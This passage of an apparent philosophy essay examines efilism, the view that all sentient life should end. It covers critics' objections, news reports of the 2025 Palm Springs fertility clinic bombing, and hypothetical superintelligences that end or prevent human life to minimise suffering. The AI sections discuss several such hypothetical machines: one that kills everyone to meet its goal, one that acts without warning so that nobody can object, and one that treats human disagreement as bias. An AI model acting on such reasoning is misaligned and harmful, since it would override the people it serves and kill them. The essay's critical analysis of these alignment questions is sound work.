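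Mosher also insists that no god created the universe. Huertas García, who shares his wish for all life to end, thinks the argument doesn't need this claim. A creator could have had a bad purpose, or a good one that wasn't worth the suffering it required, so someone could believe in God and still accept the rest of the argument.

The description of life in the second step mixes facts with value judgments. Animals do consume and reproduce, but calling their needs addictions implies that they would be better off without those needs. That is usually true of an alcoholic's craving, but an efilist has to show that it is also true of a gazelle's thirst. The description also leaves out much of what animals do, such as playing and looking after their young. An efilist can reply that these activities also exist because they helped to spread genes, but an activity can have an evolutionary cause and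 still be enjoyable.

The third step is right that people get restless when they have nothing to do and that desires return after being satisfied, but it doesn't follow that satisfaction is only relief. Corey Anton, a professor who debated Mosher online and defends having children, gives the example of athletes who accept pain because they value the growth that comes with it. He thinks nobody else has the right to deny them that pain. An efilist can answer that ambition is one more craving, and that the athletes would have been better off never having had it. This is a disagreement about whether ambition is worth having, which no study of athletes could settle.

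Some accounts of efilism make a weaker claim about pleasure. The Wayward Axolotl (2017), a pseudonymous blog, starts from hedonism and altruism, and gives pleasure positive value and pain negative value. This version requires evidence that life contains more pain than pleasure, a factual claim that nobody has established. The stronger claim, that satisfaction is only relief, doesn't require that comparison, but far fewer people will accept it. An efilist has to choose between the two claims, because evidence that pain is common can't show that pleasure is worthless.

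Mosher has a separate answer to the objection that beauty would be lost. He thinks a mountain is beautiful only if somebody is there to find it beautiful, so an empty world would contain no unseen beauty. But nobody would be there to appreciate the absence of pain either, which is the difficulty that critics found in Benatar's asymmetry.

Nobody agrees to be born, but whether this makes birth wrong is a moral question, and Huertas García doubts that a lack of consent is enough. He imagines his family, who are short of money, buying him a birthday cake after he has told them not to, and he thinks they have done something admirable. A more serious problem is that animals can't agree to their own extinction either. If an act is wrong whenever the one affected hasn't consented to it, then what efilists propose is also wrong. Their argument would be stronger if they dropped the appeal to consent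 and relied on suffering alone.

The step about responsibility also combines a fact with a moral judgement. As far as anyone knows, no other species could decide to end or reform nature, and suffering in the wild will continue if people do nothing. Many people accept that being able to help can create a duty to help, as when someone sees a child drowning. But a rescuer normally aims to save the child's life. To conclude that animals should cease to exist, an efilist must also judge that nothing in their lives makes up for the suffering.

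### Sentient life or all life?

Mosher took the name from "life", and he blames DNA for making suffering possible, but most of his examples are about sentient animals. Huertas García finds this confusing. If suffering is the problem, there is no reason to eliminate bacteria and grass, but if they survive, they might evolve into something that can suffer. The mass extinction at the end of the Permian period, about 250 million years ago, wiped out between 81% and 96% of species, and humans still evolved afterward.

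Huertas García concludes that all life should end, and he changes the reason to fit. On his view, something bad happens whenever a living thing ends up in a worse state than before, even if it feels nothing. A cell is harmed when it loses the part it uses to process proteins, whereas cutting a stone in half only changes it. This gives him a consistent reason for including bacteria, but it gives up the most persuasive part of the original argument. People worry about a burnt dog because it hurts, and that reason doesn't apply to a damaged cell.

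An efilist could instead hold that suffering is the only reason to end life, and treat ending other life as a precaution. That is more coherent, but it makes the task far larger than ending animal life, so it is much less likely that anyone could finish it.

### The charge of hubris

Benatar and MacCormack disagree about whether a world full of wild animals would be good, but both call efilism hubris. Benatar doubts human competence because people have such a poor record of reducing suffering. The plan to end all sentient life is also oddly hopeful for a pessimistic philosophy, since a pessimist would expect an attempt to fix all of nature to go wrong.

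MacCormack doubts that people have the right to end all life. She compares efilism to culling, in which people kill animals to restore an imagined natural balance that people themselves have usually upset. She grants that efilism encourages antinatalism and often veganism, but she denies that it is a form of antinatalism. In her view, efilism hijacks Buddhist philosophy by moving from the claim that all life is suffering to the claim that all life must cease.

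Häyry is sceptical on both grounds. A utilitarian shouldn't start something they can't expect to do any good, and nobody knows enough about how to reduce wild animals' birth rates or what would happen afterwards. He also suspects that people who made wild animals infertile might be doing it largely to ease their own minds.

Efilists answer that leaving animals alone is also a choice. If people could prevent suffering and decide not to, they can't claim to have had no part in what follows. And if they die out first, nobody will be left to change the decision. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks non-interference needs no justification, and it raises some difficulty for MacCormack, who would sterilise farm animals before humans disappeared but leave wild ones alone. It is less effective against Benatar, because choosing not to act may still be right, as when a person who can't swim stays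 on the riverbank while someone drowns.

The reply also doesn't show that killing is the only alternative to neglect. Akerma would sterilise wild animals, which would prevent new lives without ending existing ones.

It is awkward for efilists too, because if humans must not die out before the animals do, people have to keep having children until the animals are gone. If that took 300 years, about ten more generations would be born without having agreed to it. An efilist could defend these births as the lesser evil, much as Benatar considers a few extra births justifiable if they make humanity's decline less miserable. But Benatar's plan has a foreseeable end, whereas efilists can't say how many generations they would need because they don't know how to end sentient life.

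Some antinatalists object most to what efilists have said about violence. Huertas García describes an open letter from the antinatalist community that condemns efilism and collects statements in which Mosher and other efilists justify violence. Torres quotes a leading advocate who thinks almost any means would probably be justifiable if it ended suffering for good. Mosher's website is gentler. It calls for compassion and sober judgement, allows that people may live out their own lives, and speaks of a "graceful exit strategy", though preferring a graceful exit doesn't rule out other kinds. Huertas García couldn't tell whether Mosher softened the website after the events of May 2025.

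### The Palm Springs bombing

On Saturday 17 May 2025, a 25-year-old man set off a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and died in the blast. Four other people were hurt (KFF Health News, *Authorities Say Alleged Calif. IVF Clinic Bomber Was Critical Of Procreation*). No patients were there that day, and the FBI said all the embryos were safe. The explosion gutted the clinic and broke windows in nearby buildings. Officials called the attack terrorism and said the site was possibly the largest bomb scene ever in Southern California (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs*, Associated Press, 2025).

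The Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*, a press release summarising a court affidavit, names promortalism and antinatalism as the attacker's motives. It describes these as the belief that nobody should be born without their consent and that it is best not to exist. Lawfare reported that the FBI also spoke of "nihilistic ideations". NPR (2025) reported that the attacker had not previously come to the FBI's attention.

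An attacker's stated beliefs may not fully explain the attack. Gizmodo describes the man as struggling with personal problems, including the loss of someone close to him. He directed readers to Mosher's videos, but The Intercept (2025) found that he also recommended the writings of a school shooter, which fits poorly with the aim of reducing suffering. Extremism researchers at GNET (2025) concluded that he knew efilism was obscure and wanted more people to hear of it. Publicity may therefore have been part of his purpose, along with whatever effect he thought the attack would have on births.

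Mosher posted a video the next day denouncing the bombing. The moderators of a vegan antinatalist forum on Reddit called it "unjustifiable, incoherent, immoral, and disgusting", and Reddit shut down the efilism forum for breaking its rules on violence. Groups representing fertility doctors and clinics condemned the attack and warned of the threats their members already face. Torres pointed out that most antinatalists reject violence.

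In early June, federal agents arrested a 32-year-old man from Washington state when he arrived in New York after Poland deported him. Prosecutors charged him with giving material support to terrorists. They alleged that he shared the attacker's views, supplied materials for the bomb and stayed at the attacker's home earlier that year. According to Ding and colleagues, authorities said the two had met in online forums through their shared opposition to human procreation.

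He died in federal custody in Los Angeles on 24 June (Scripps News, *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*). The county medical examiner ruled his death a suicide (Roberts, 2025, *Alleged Accomplice of Palm Springs Fertility Clinic Bomber Died by Suicide*). He was never tried on the allegations, and the law presumed him innocent.

The California bombing has no bearing on whether efilism's premises are true, including the claim that an animal's thirst is like an addiction. One attacker also can't show how likely efilists are to become violent, particularly when nobody knows whether there are hundreds of them or thousands. But the bombing makes it harder to treat efilism as only a thought experiment about a red button. At least one person who accepted its conclusion took it as a reason to hurt people, even though nothing he did could have ended all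 sentient life.

The attack failed even by efilist standards, because it caused suffering, prevented none that anyone can identify, and led Reddit to close a forum where efilists could argue their case. Huertas García adds that the attacker ignored the principle of consent, because the people he injured had not agreed to the attack. Efilists therefore have reasons to condemn him, as Mosher did. But most of these reasons apply only because the attack achieved nothing, and efilists already set consent aside when they propose to end the lives of animals. Most people think that bombing a clinic would be wrong even if it reduced suffering, and an efilist who accepts any effective means can't agree with them.

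## What would a superintelligence that minimised suffering do?

No efilist has anything like the red button, but a superintelligence might, so several philosophers have asked what one would do if it aimed to reduce suffering. The answer depends largely on how its designers word that goal and what other goals and rules they give it.

### A machine with a single goal

A superintelligence whose only goal was to minimise total future suffering could do no better than an empty world, though a paradise where nobody ever suffers would tie with it. But if the superintelligence were uncertain about the future, it would have to compare expected totals, and beings in a paradise might one day start to suffer again. If each year carried a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that would cause 1,000 units of suffering, the expected suffering would be 0.001 units a year, or 1,000 units over a million years.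 The superintelligence would therefore end all sentient life if doing so caused only 5 units of suffering and nothing sentient would ever evolve again.

Kinder-sounding goals can also lead to killing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers never intended. A summary of his argument from the IEET, a technology think tank, gives the example of a machine told to make people smile. Its programmers imagine it telling jokes, but it could paralyse everyone's face into a smile. *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* (2019) repeats an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a machine told to make all people happy kills everyone, since an empty world contains no unhappy people.

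Yampolskiy's machine exploits a loophole, because its programmers wanted happy people but forgot to specify that people had to exist. A machine that ends all life to minimise suffering fulfils its goal without exploiting a loophole, so anyone who objects has to object to the goal.

*Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety* traces such failures to goals that count how people will feel after the machine acts but ignore how they feel now about what it would do. Counting their present feelings would help only if the machine had to respect their objections. If it merely added their horror to the total suffering, it could minimise that horror by acting without warning.

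*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) doubts that a machine pursuing a single goal could ever get into a position to exterminate humanity. To remove every obstacle, it would have to list all possible obstacles and compare every strategy for dealing with each one in every circumstance, which is an endless task. This is a good objection to a machine that must find the best possible plan, but a machine that settled for a workable plan wouldn't need a complete list. The objection also concerns only what the machine could do, and a world without sentient life would still best meet its goal of minimising suffering.

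Predicting that a machine built to minimise suffering would end all life is different from saying that it would be right to. Strong negative utilitarians can infer the moral claim from the prediction, because they judge actions by the same goal the machine pursues, but everyone else needs a separate argument for the moral claim.

Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses a case of Bostrom's. Suppose that classical utilitarianism is objectively true and that any superintelligence would discover this and act on it. It would turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so everyone would die, and the machine would be justified. If a superintelligence would instead keep whatever values its designers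 gave it, the designers would have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe.

Bostrom suggests a compromise of leaving the Milky Way to people and using everything else to produce pleasure. The classical utilitarian would lose almost nothing, because a hundred billion galaxies would still be available. A machine that minimised suffering would give up far more in a similar deal because, as far as anyone knows, the Milky Way contains all the suffering it was meant to remove.

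Designers could also forbid the machine to take certain actions, however it ranks their outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) proposes absolute prohibitions to stop a machine from replacing people with happier creatures, even if it ranks that outcome higher. The paper favours this over teaching the machine that humans are worth more than those creatures, because a false belief can lead to others. For example, the machine might conclude that human DNA makes people valuable, and replace them with a larger number of creatures that have human DNA but feel nothing.

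A machine prohibited from killing could rank an empty world as best and still leave everyone alone. But the prohibition has to cover everything its designers want to prevent. A rule against killing would not stop the machine from pressing the blue button, which would make everyone infertile.

### A benevolent machine

So far the trouble has come from a goal that somebody chose or worded badly. The German philosopher Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a machine that has no such fault and still decides that it would be better if there were no more people. His scenario goes as follows:

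1. A superintelligence comes into existence that knows more than all of humanity and reasons better about everything, including morality. Its creators accept it as a moral authority.
2. It is benevolent. It respects people's interests and the values they gave it, and it already helps them in many ways.
3. It discovers that sentient beings suffer far more often than they could ever notice themselves, because evolution has built self-deception into their nervous systems.
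4. It knows that people want as much happiness as possible. However, it finds that biological creatures almost never have lives in which the good outweighs the bad, or even matches it.
5. It finds that suffering isn't just the opposite of happiness. Someone who suffers urgently wants things to change, and feels that they are losing control and even coming apart. The machine concludes that minimising suffering is an even higher value than happiness, and that people hold this value without realising it.
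6. Nobody can suffer from not existing, so it concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. It knows that people can't accept this because of their "existence bias", a tendency to do almost anything to go on existing, even when that is irrational. It then "decides to act benevolently".

Metzinger imagines the machine trying to persuade humanity to end its own existence peacefully, and he notes that antinatalists generally don't want to kill anyone. He doesn't say exactly what the machine would do, predict that the scenario will happen, or give it a probability. The scenario is meant to show that a machine could arrive at antinatalism for purely ethical reasons, with nothing having gone wrong.

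The conclusion is about future beings, so it supports preventing births rather than killing. But if minimising suffering is the machine's most important goal, it needs a further reason to spare people already alive. Metzinger (2016) offers one in an earlier essay, *Suffering*. He argues that a negative utilitarian who wants to be effective needs the cooperation of the beings she is trying to help, so she might respect the right to exist of everyone already born and only prevent new births. This makes respect for existing lives a concession to people's biases, and a superintelligence that didn't need their cooperation would have no reason to make it.

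The step from how suffering feels to how much it matters is also weak. An itch is harder to ignore than contentment, but few people would give up a happy year to avoid one. In *Suffering*, Metzinger openly assumes, rather than argues, that reducing suffering is much more important than maximising happiness. He expects research to confirm that the two are asymmetrical. Research might show that suffering feels more urgent than happiness, but whether it matters more is a moral question.

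The argument depends on the claim that the bad outweighs the good in almost every life. Discovering that people overlook much of their suffering doesn't establish this either, since people can overrate lives that are still good on balance. Metzinger admits that the scenario's factual premise might be false.

In *Die mitfühlende Superintelligenz, die Böses schafft*, a German newspaper version of the essay, Metzinger (2017) suggests that the scenario might explain why nobody has found signs of alien civilisations. Perhaps they all built such machines and then died out. For this to explain the silence, the machines would have to disappear or fall silent too. He says that a fully rational superintelligence would have no trouble ending its own existence if it saw good reason to. But a machine that cared about all suffering would have a reason to continue, since it might be able to prevent suffering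 on other planets.

### Moments worth reliving

*Suffering* supports its claim that people overlook how bad their lives are with small pilot studies of advanced philosophy students in Mainz. Metzinger asked them to imagine an afterlife in which moments they chose from their lives would replay forever in random order. For a week, their phones vibrated ten times a day at random, and each time they had to decide whether to include the moment just before. On average they chose 11.8 moments, or almost 31% of those they rated. In a second version, which asked only whether they would like to relive the moment in this life, the figure was a little over 28%.

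The students were surprised by how low their scores were, and many began to explain them away. One said happiness wasn't the most important thing in life and that a doctoral dissertation would contribute to human knowledge. Metzinger suggests that evolution may have made people good at explaining away such results. A creature that noticed how few of its moments were worth repeating might lose the will to reproduce, so natural selection would favour creatures that believe their lives are better than they are. He calls this idea speculative and says the data can't count as significant.

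The question about the afterlife is also a poor test of whether life is good. Suppose a third of someone's moments rate 9 out of 10 for pleasure and the rest rate 5. If only the chosen moments will play forever, it makes sense to choose only the 9s, because adding the 5s would make eternity less pleasant on average. That person would choose about 33% of their moments even though none of them were bad.

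The second version avoids this problem, but people can decline to relive a tram ride without thinking it was worse than nothing. Asking whether they would rather have been unconscious would come closer to what Metzinger needs to know. One student objected that most moments are neither good nor bad, and the suggestion that students were explaining their scores away doesn't adequately answer this objection.

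### Changing minds instead of ending lives

Metzinger also describes an alternative, Scenario 2, in which meditation, new drugs or brain technology might make people's lives worth living. The superintelligence could help by changing how human brains work so that people's lives were good on balance. It might even free people from the contrast between pleasure and pain and lead them to a selfless kind of awareness.

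This weakens the original argument, because a machine that respects both people's wish to live and their wish not to suffer should prefer a solution that satisfies both. It would have reason to choose non-existence only if changing minds were impossible or too risky. Metzinger asks what people would do if the machine told them that only the original scenario was justifiable, but he doesn't say why it would conclude this.

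He points out that Scenario 2 would leave wild animals suffering even if all 7.3 billion people became "vegan Buddhas". He thinks even a superintelligence probably couldn't free these animals from suffering. But it couldn't end their existence either without reaching every population. Preventing births might still be easier than redesigning the brains of thousands of species, so animals give the machine a better reason to choose non-existence than people do.

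### Who decides what "ethics" means?

In *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, Gloor objects that the scenario leaves out the most important decision. He suspects that there is no single correct way to teach a machine ethics. Before the machine can help anyone work out what is right, its designers have to tell it what counts as an ethical question and as a good answer. People use words like "altruism" loosely and with different meanings. Training the machine on examples doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to choose and label them.

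Suppose a woman with chronic back pain has more bad hours than good ones but wants to live and finish a novel. One machine infers people's values from what they do. Because she goes to the doctor and buys groceries, it concludes that she wants to live. Gloor notes that such a machine would never find people biased, because it treats whatever they choose as what they value. A second machine adds up her experiences and concludes that her life is bad. A third works out what she would want if she were better informed and more consistent. Its answer depends on whether its designers treat her attachment to the novel as one of her values or as something that clouds her judgement. Each machine's designers could truthfully say that they had asked it for ethical advice.

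How the machine measures suffering also affects the result. *Suffering* proposes a smallest unit, the "negative self-model moment", in which a conscious being has a bad experience, feels it as its own and can't step back from it. If the machine just counted these moments, a second of mild boredom would count as much as a second of agony. The machine would also ignore any animal with no sense of itself, however much pain the animal seemed to be in. Metzinger lists the choice of measure among the scenario's "technical issues", along with whether avoiding suffering has absolute or relative priority. In earlier sections, choices like these decided whether ending all life came out best.

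Metzinger's own view of morality makes Gloor's objection harder to answer. If there were moral facts, a superintelligence might discover them no matter how its designers had worded its instructions. Metzinger denies that there are any. He says the machine is only trying to make people's moral intuitions consistent and to work out what is in their best interest. But people can make conflicting intuitions consistent in many ways, and someone has to tell the machine which to prefer.

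Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses who has the right to make such decisions when people disagree deeply about values. One approach it describes is minimalist, in which designers keep the machine within some plausible set of human values and concentrate on avoiding unsafe outcomes. Such a machine might still produce an argument for antinatalism, but acting on that argument would not be part of its task.

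Gloor's objection doesn't show that the BAAN scenario's conclusion is wrong. If designers' choices could lead a machine to antinatalism, other choices could lead it to a favourable view of human life, which would be no more trustworthy.

### Is refusing to die out a bias?

Metzinger could reply that people would reject the machine's conclusion whatever its designers had done, because existence bias prevents them from taking it seriously. Gloor thinks the concept of existence bias has substantial merit, and he points out that people have had serious moral blind spots before, such as slave owners, who had strong motives for rejecting good arguments. So even if nearly everyone disagreed with the machine, that wouldn't prove it wrong.

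But an evolutionary explanation of the will to live doesn't prove the machine right either. Natural selection also explains why people hate pain. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it should equally discredit the wish not to suffer, and the machine would have no reason to minimise suffering.

Calling something a bias also implies a standard that people are failing to meet. A ruler can show that someone has misjudged the length of a line, but Metzinger doesn't think any moral facts could show that the wish to live is mistaken, so the machine can compare that wish only with a person's other values. "Bias" seems a fair word if someone clings to life out of terror while agreeing that nothing ahead of them is worth having. The woman who wants to finish her novel is different, because her wish to live follows from something else she values. Gloor similarly objects that looking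 only at suffering and happiness leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

The machine's judgement also risks becoming impossible to challenge if agreement with it counts as rational and disagreement counts as bias. Having no wish to live doesn't automatically make the machine a better judge, just as never having wanted children doesn't make someone an expert on whether parents are making a mistake.

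Gloor suggests that people might accept the conclusion if the machine could persuade them by argument alone, without trickery. This is a reasonable condition, but it would be hard to tell whether a superintelligence had met it. Torres imagines one with a "superpower" of social manipulation persuading everybody to stop having children. A machine that persuasive could presumably also convince people of something false, so they would need a way to check its argument without relying on the machine.

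If the superintelligence couldn't persuade people to accept the antinatalist conclusion, they would have to decide whether to trust the way they had set it up or their own sense of which outcomes are unacceptable. They could forbid that conclusion in advance, but Gloor notes that this would make the preference for existence over suffering an axiom that nobody may question. If they didn't forbid it, the machine's inquiry might reach a conclusion unrelated to what they care about. The choice is easier if the machine may only give advice, because people can listen to an argument for dying out and still decide against it.

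### Whose values should count?

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a way for a superintelligence to follow people's values without being bound by their mistakes. The superintelligence would aim for what humans would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Extrapolated" means that it works out what people would want under these better conditions, and "coherent" means that it looks for wishes that agree. It would do this using detailed models of people's minds, without altering their brains.

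If the machine consulted only humans, it would aim to end sentient life only if better-informed people would agree on that goal. This seems unlikely, since even philosophers who have thought about the question for decades disagree. But informed people might well agree to have fewer children, or to reduce their own suffering in the way that Metzinger's Scenario 2 describes.

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that the machine should extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He compares Yudkowsky's proposal, which consults only humans, to one that consults only men, or only the head of the company that builds the machine. The people consulted might care about everyone else, but nobody would want to rely on that. Animals have even more reason to worry, given how people treat them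 on farms.

He is especially concerned about s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. A machine that served only humans might spread wildlife to other planets because people enjoy nature, or run vast numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer. If the victims' own wishes counted as soon as they existed, the machine would almost certainly intervene.

The timing matters because a machine that counted the wishes of everyone who would exist after it acted could rig the result by creating an enormous number of digital minds with very simple wishes, satisfying them all and ignoring everybody else. Moret therefore wants the machine to consult only beings that exist at the time, and to add others as they come to exist.

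Moret's rule also weakens the case for ending all life. Metzinger's machine acts in the interest of future beings, but under this rule their wishes don't count until they exist. Unless existing beings want to prevent new births, nobody's wishes count in favour of preventing them. Killing everyone would also be hard to justify, since it would go against the wishes of the beings the machine is supposed to serve.

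But including animals could bring the machine closer to an antinatalist conclusion. If wild animals make up more than 99% of sentient beings, as Vinding estimates, and every being's wishes count equally, humans would have less than 1% of the say. Nobody knows what a better-informed cod would want. It might want a safer ocean, or it might judge that a species in which nearly all the young die soon after hatching should stop breeding. Moret admits he has no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. He doesn't think predators' wishes would lead to large-scale violence, because the potential victims' wish not to suffer would outweigh them.

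Yampolskiy has argued that extrapolation would in effect replace humanity, because the values in charge would belong to beings very different from people today. Moret answers that only the models would change, and that better-informed minds wouldn't choose to kill everyone and create new beings instead. He says nobody seriously defends doing this, but some philosophers have accepted the classical utilitarian argument for replacement, at least in theory. His answer also doesn't address efilists, who would end all life without replacing it. Still, he is right that anyone who predicts wiser minds would choose to kill everybody is already assuming that this is the wiser view.

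Moret isn't sure that anyone should try to build such a machine. People who want it to consider only humans might fight the plan and leave animals worse off. A machine that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and fail to detect that they were suffering. A mistake that reversed its goal would be worse, because the machine would then work against the wishes of every sentient being. Likewise, if someone entered the goal of the simple optimiser at the start of this section with the wrong sign, it would try to cause as much suffering as possible.

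### Would a kinder machine make extinction less bad?

Torres, who is sceptical that superintelligence will kill everyone, asks why it would be bad if it did. Equivalence theorists think extinction is only as bad as the process of dying out, so it would matter a great deal to them whether the superintelligence cared about suffering. If it did, it would try to make the process as painless as possible, and their main remaining objection would be that it cut people's lives short.

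Torres, who holds a qualified version of this view, adds the despair of people who know the world is about to end. A machine that minimised suffering could prevent this despair by not telling anyone what was coming, but this would also take away people's only chance to object.

People may also underestimate how bad it would be to kill eight billion people. Torres cites research on psychic numbing, which finds that people feel less empathy as the number of victims grows. Four murders seem much worse than three, but hardly anyone feels the difference between 1,984,723 war deaths and 1,984,724. An unbiased machine would have to correct for this numbing as well as for existence bias, which may make people value survival too highly, and it might end up more opposed to killing than people are.

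Many further-loss theorists would object almost as much if the machine ended life gently, because they care most about the future people who would never exist. Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> or more digital people could one day live. A classical utilitarian who expects them to be happy would consider their loss far worse than eight billion deaths. But for a machine that minimised suffering, preventing the terrible lives among them would be the greatest success, even if very few of them had such lives.

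Some further-loss theorists might not call the result human extinction. Torres points out that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include a superintelligence built by people. If it ended all sentient life and carried on alone, humanity would have survived by this definition, even if the machine felt nothing. Other philosophers count artificial descendants as human only if they matter morally at least as much as people do. A machine that felt nothing probably wouldn't meet that condition. One that could suffer would have a reason to end its own existence too.

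## Would an attempt to end all life cause wars and add to suffering?

A superintelligence that set out to end sentient life would face billions of people who wanted to go on living. Metzinger thinks it is easy to predict that people "would immediately declare war" on his benevolent machine. He thinks they would probably fight even if it only offered to change their brains so that their lives became worth living.

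If he is right, an attempt to end all life is a problem even for people who want only to minimise suffering and care nothing for happiness or rights. If the attempt started a war and then failed, it could lead to more suffering than doing nothing, and a strong negative utilitarian would have to call it wrong. This objection doesn't dispute the argument's moral premises, only the factual premise that sentient life can be ended completely and permanently with less suffering than any alternative would involve.

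Metzinger may exaggerate how quickly the war would come. In his scenario, the machine starts by trying to persuade people, and antinatalists have argued for the same conclusion for years without provoking a war. But people would have far more reason to fear a machine that could impose its view, and they could be expected to resist an attempt to kill them.

### How small would the chance of failure have to be?

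In the earlier example with three options, letting life continue led to 200 units of suffering and ending it led to 5. The 5 assumed that the attempt would work. Suppose that a failed attempt would lead to 10,000 units, counting both the war and everything that came after it. If p is the chance of failure, the expected suffering from making the attempt is

5 × (1 − p) + 10,000 × p = 5 + 9,995p.

This is more than 200 when p is greater than 195 ÷ 9,995, or about 1.95%.

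| Chance of failure | Expected suffering if someone makes the attempt | Compared with 200 for continuing |
|---:|---:|---|
| 0% | 5 | Better |
| 1% | 105 | Better |
| 1.95% | 200 | About equal |
| 5% | 505 | Worse |
| 50% | 5,003 | Worse |

An attempt would need about a 98% chance of success to reduce expected suffering, because failure would add 9,800 units, about fifty times the 195 units that success would prevent. Few people have ever had odds that good when doing something difficult for the first time against determined opposition.

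Knutsson notes that his argument hardly depends on whether a theory judges acts by their actual or their expected results. The difference matters more to someone deciding what to do. If only actual results count, a reckless attempt with a 90% chance of failure would have been right if it worked. But nobody could know beforehand whether it would work, so a minimiser has to decide based on expected suffering.

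The figure of 1.95% also depends on how long life would otherwise last. Suppose it would last a hundred times longer, so that continuing would lead to 20,000 units of suffering, while a failed attempt would still add only 9,800. A minimiser should then make the attempt unless the chance of failure is above 67%. Over a long enough future, even a terrible war would add little to the total, so a minimiser could accept a chance of failure that most people would consider far too high.

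### What if an attempt failed halfway?

The war matters less over a long future only if its harm eventually passes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* gives a reason why it might not. (The Center is a research organisation concerned with future suffering.) A catastrophe that most people survived would make further wars more likely. Countries at war take more risks to develop powerful technology first, as they did with nuclear weapons, and find it harder to cooperate. They might therefore rush to build artificial general intelligence, an AI at least as capable as people in most areas. Whoever won that race would have less reason to consider anyone else's values, including the wish to reduce suffering.

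The Center on Long-Term Risk guesses that a future shaped by such a race could be 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000% worse than one in which people built the technology slowly and together. We can apply these guesses to a failed attempt to end life, assuming a future so long that the war itself adds little to total suffering, and work out what risk of failure a minimiser would accept. If failure increased later suffering by 10%, the attempt would be worse than letting life continue only if the chance of failure was above about 91%. The limit would be 50% if failure doubled later suffering, and about 9% if failure made it eleven times as great (1,000% greater).

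So over a very long future, the objection is strong only if a failed attempt would make the world permanently much worse. Nobody knows whether it would. Survivors might become more violent, or they might become more cautious and build better institutions. The Center calls the question "quite unsettled", and a 2015 note expresses less confidence than the original article that preventing catastrophes would reduce suffering. The note still advises negative utilitarians to work on more clearly beneficial projects, such as research on how to help wild animals.

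### Suffering while dying out

Even a successful attempt could cause much more than 5 units of suffering if it took time and people knew about it. Torres proposes a "no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis", that dying out may cause kinds of suffering that other disasters don't, partly because people couldn't comfort themselves with the thought that it wasn't the end of the world.

In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man*, a pandemic leaves Lionel Verney alone on Earth. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler thinks that if people knew humanity was about to end, many would become despondent and lose their attachment to much of what makes their lives valuable, even while they were still surrounded by others. A disease researcher, for example, might see no reason to carry on if there would be no future patients.

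This despair weakens the case for an attempt even if everything goes to plan. If it raised the suffering caused by success from 5 units to 150, success would prevent only 50 units, and a chance of failure above about 0.5% would be too high. If despair raised that suffering above 200 units, the attempt would be worse than letting life continue, even if it was certain to work. As before, this would matter less if the future were longer, because the last generation's despair would happen only once, however much later suffering was prevented.

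Scheffler's prediction is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it on a real last generation. A last generation that had chosen not to have children, and thought this was right, might be much less unhappy than one sterilised without its consent.

### What if only humans disappeared?

An attempt could kill all humans but leave wild animals to suffer with nobody to help them. Knutsson adds that without people there would be room for more wild animals. Suppose that wild animals account for 180 of the 200 units of future suffering, and that their numbers would grow by a fifth once farms and cities were gone. They would then suffer 216 units, more than the 200 that people and animals would have suffered together.

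Pilz, Bergman and colleagues, who set out to criticise the case for preventing human extinction, doubt that people would ever help wild animals if humanity survived. Many environmentalists and conservationists strongly oppose intervening in nature, and people might even take wild animals to other planets and multiply their suffering. If this doubt is right, wild animals would lose little if people disappeared. The critics agreed to argue this side before doing much of their research, and Pilz ended up disagreeing with it. He thinks humans will probably create more value than disvalue. Their doubt is still reasonable, but even a small chance that people will one day help wild animals on a large scale would make human extinction a serious loss to a minimiser.

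Using an AI to end all life would carry a different risk. As Knutsson explains, an AI with almost any goal might spread beyond Earth to collect resources for it, and might create enormous numbers of sentient beings in the process. Some might exist in simulations, and others might be what Pilz and colleagues call "suffering subroutines", parts of a larger program that can themselves suffer, though they admit that this is speculative. Even a tiny chance of such a result could outweigh everything the attempt was meant to achieve. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 1 million units of suffering amounts to 1,000 expected units, five times as much as in the future the attempt was meant to prevent.

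Knutsson concludes that a negative utilitarian would probably never find it best to use an AI in this way, though he allows that an agent might one day be confident enough that the AI would act on the right values. On the other side, he mentions that people may spread suffering through space if they survive, and that extinction would prevent this. He doesn't try to settle which considerations are weightier. He claims only that they don't clearly make negative utilitarianism more likely than classical utilitarianism to recommend killing everyone.

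### Why cooperate with people who want to live?

A minimiser also has to consider what they could achieve by other means. Knutsson thinks both negative and classical utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who have different values, because compromise gives them a better chance of achieving at least their most important goals. Tomasik argues more generally in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents competing for power may all expect to do better by making a deal than by fighting until one wins everything.

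Suppose a small group opposed to suffering has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing all 200 units of suffering by force. If we ignore the harm a failed attempt would cause, the group can expect to prevent 0.2 units. Suppose it could instead offer to support other people's plans if they did more to avoid causing suffering, and this had a 50% chance of reducing suffering by a fifth. It could then expect to prevent 20 units, a hundred times as much.

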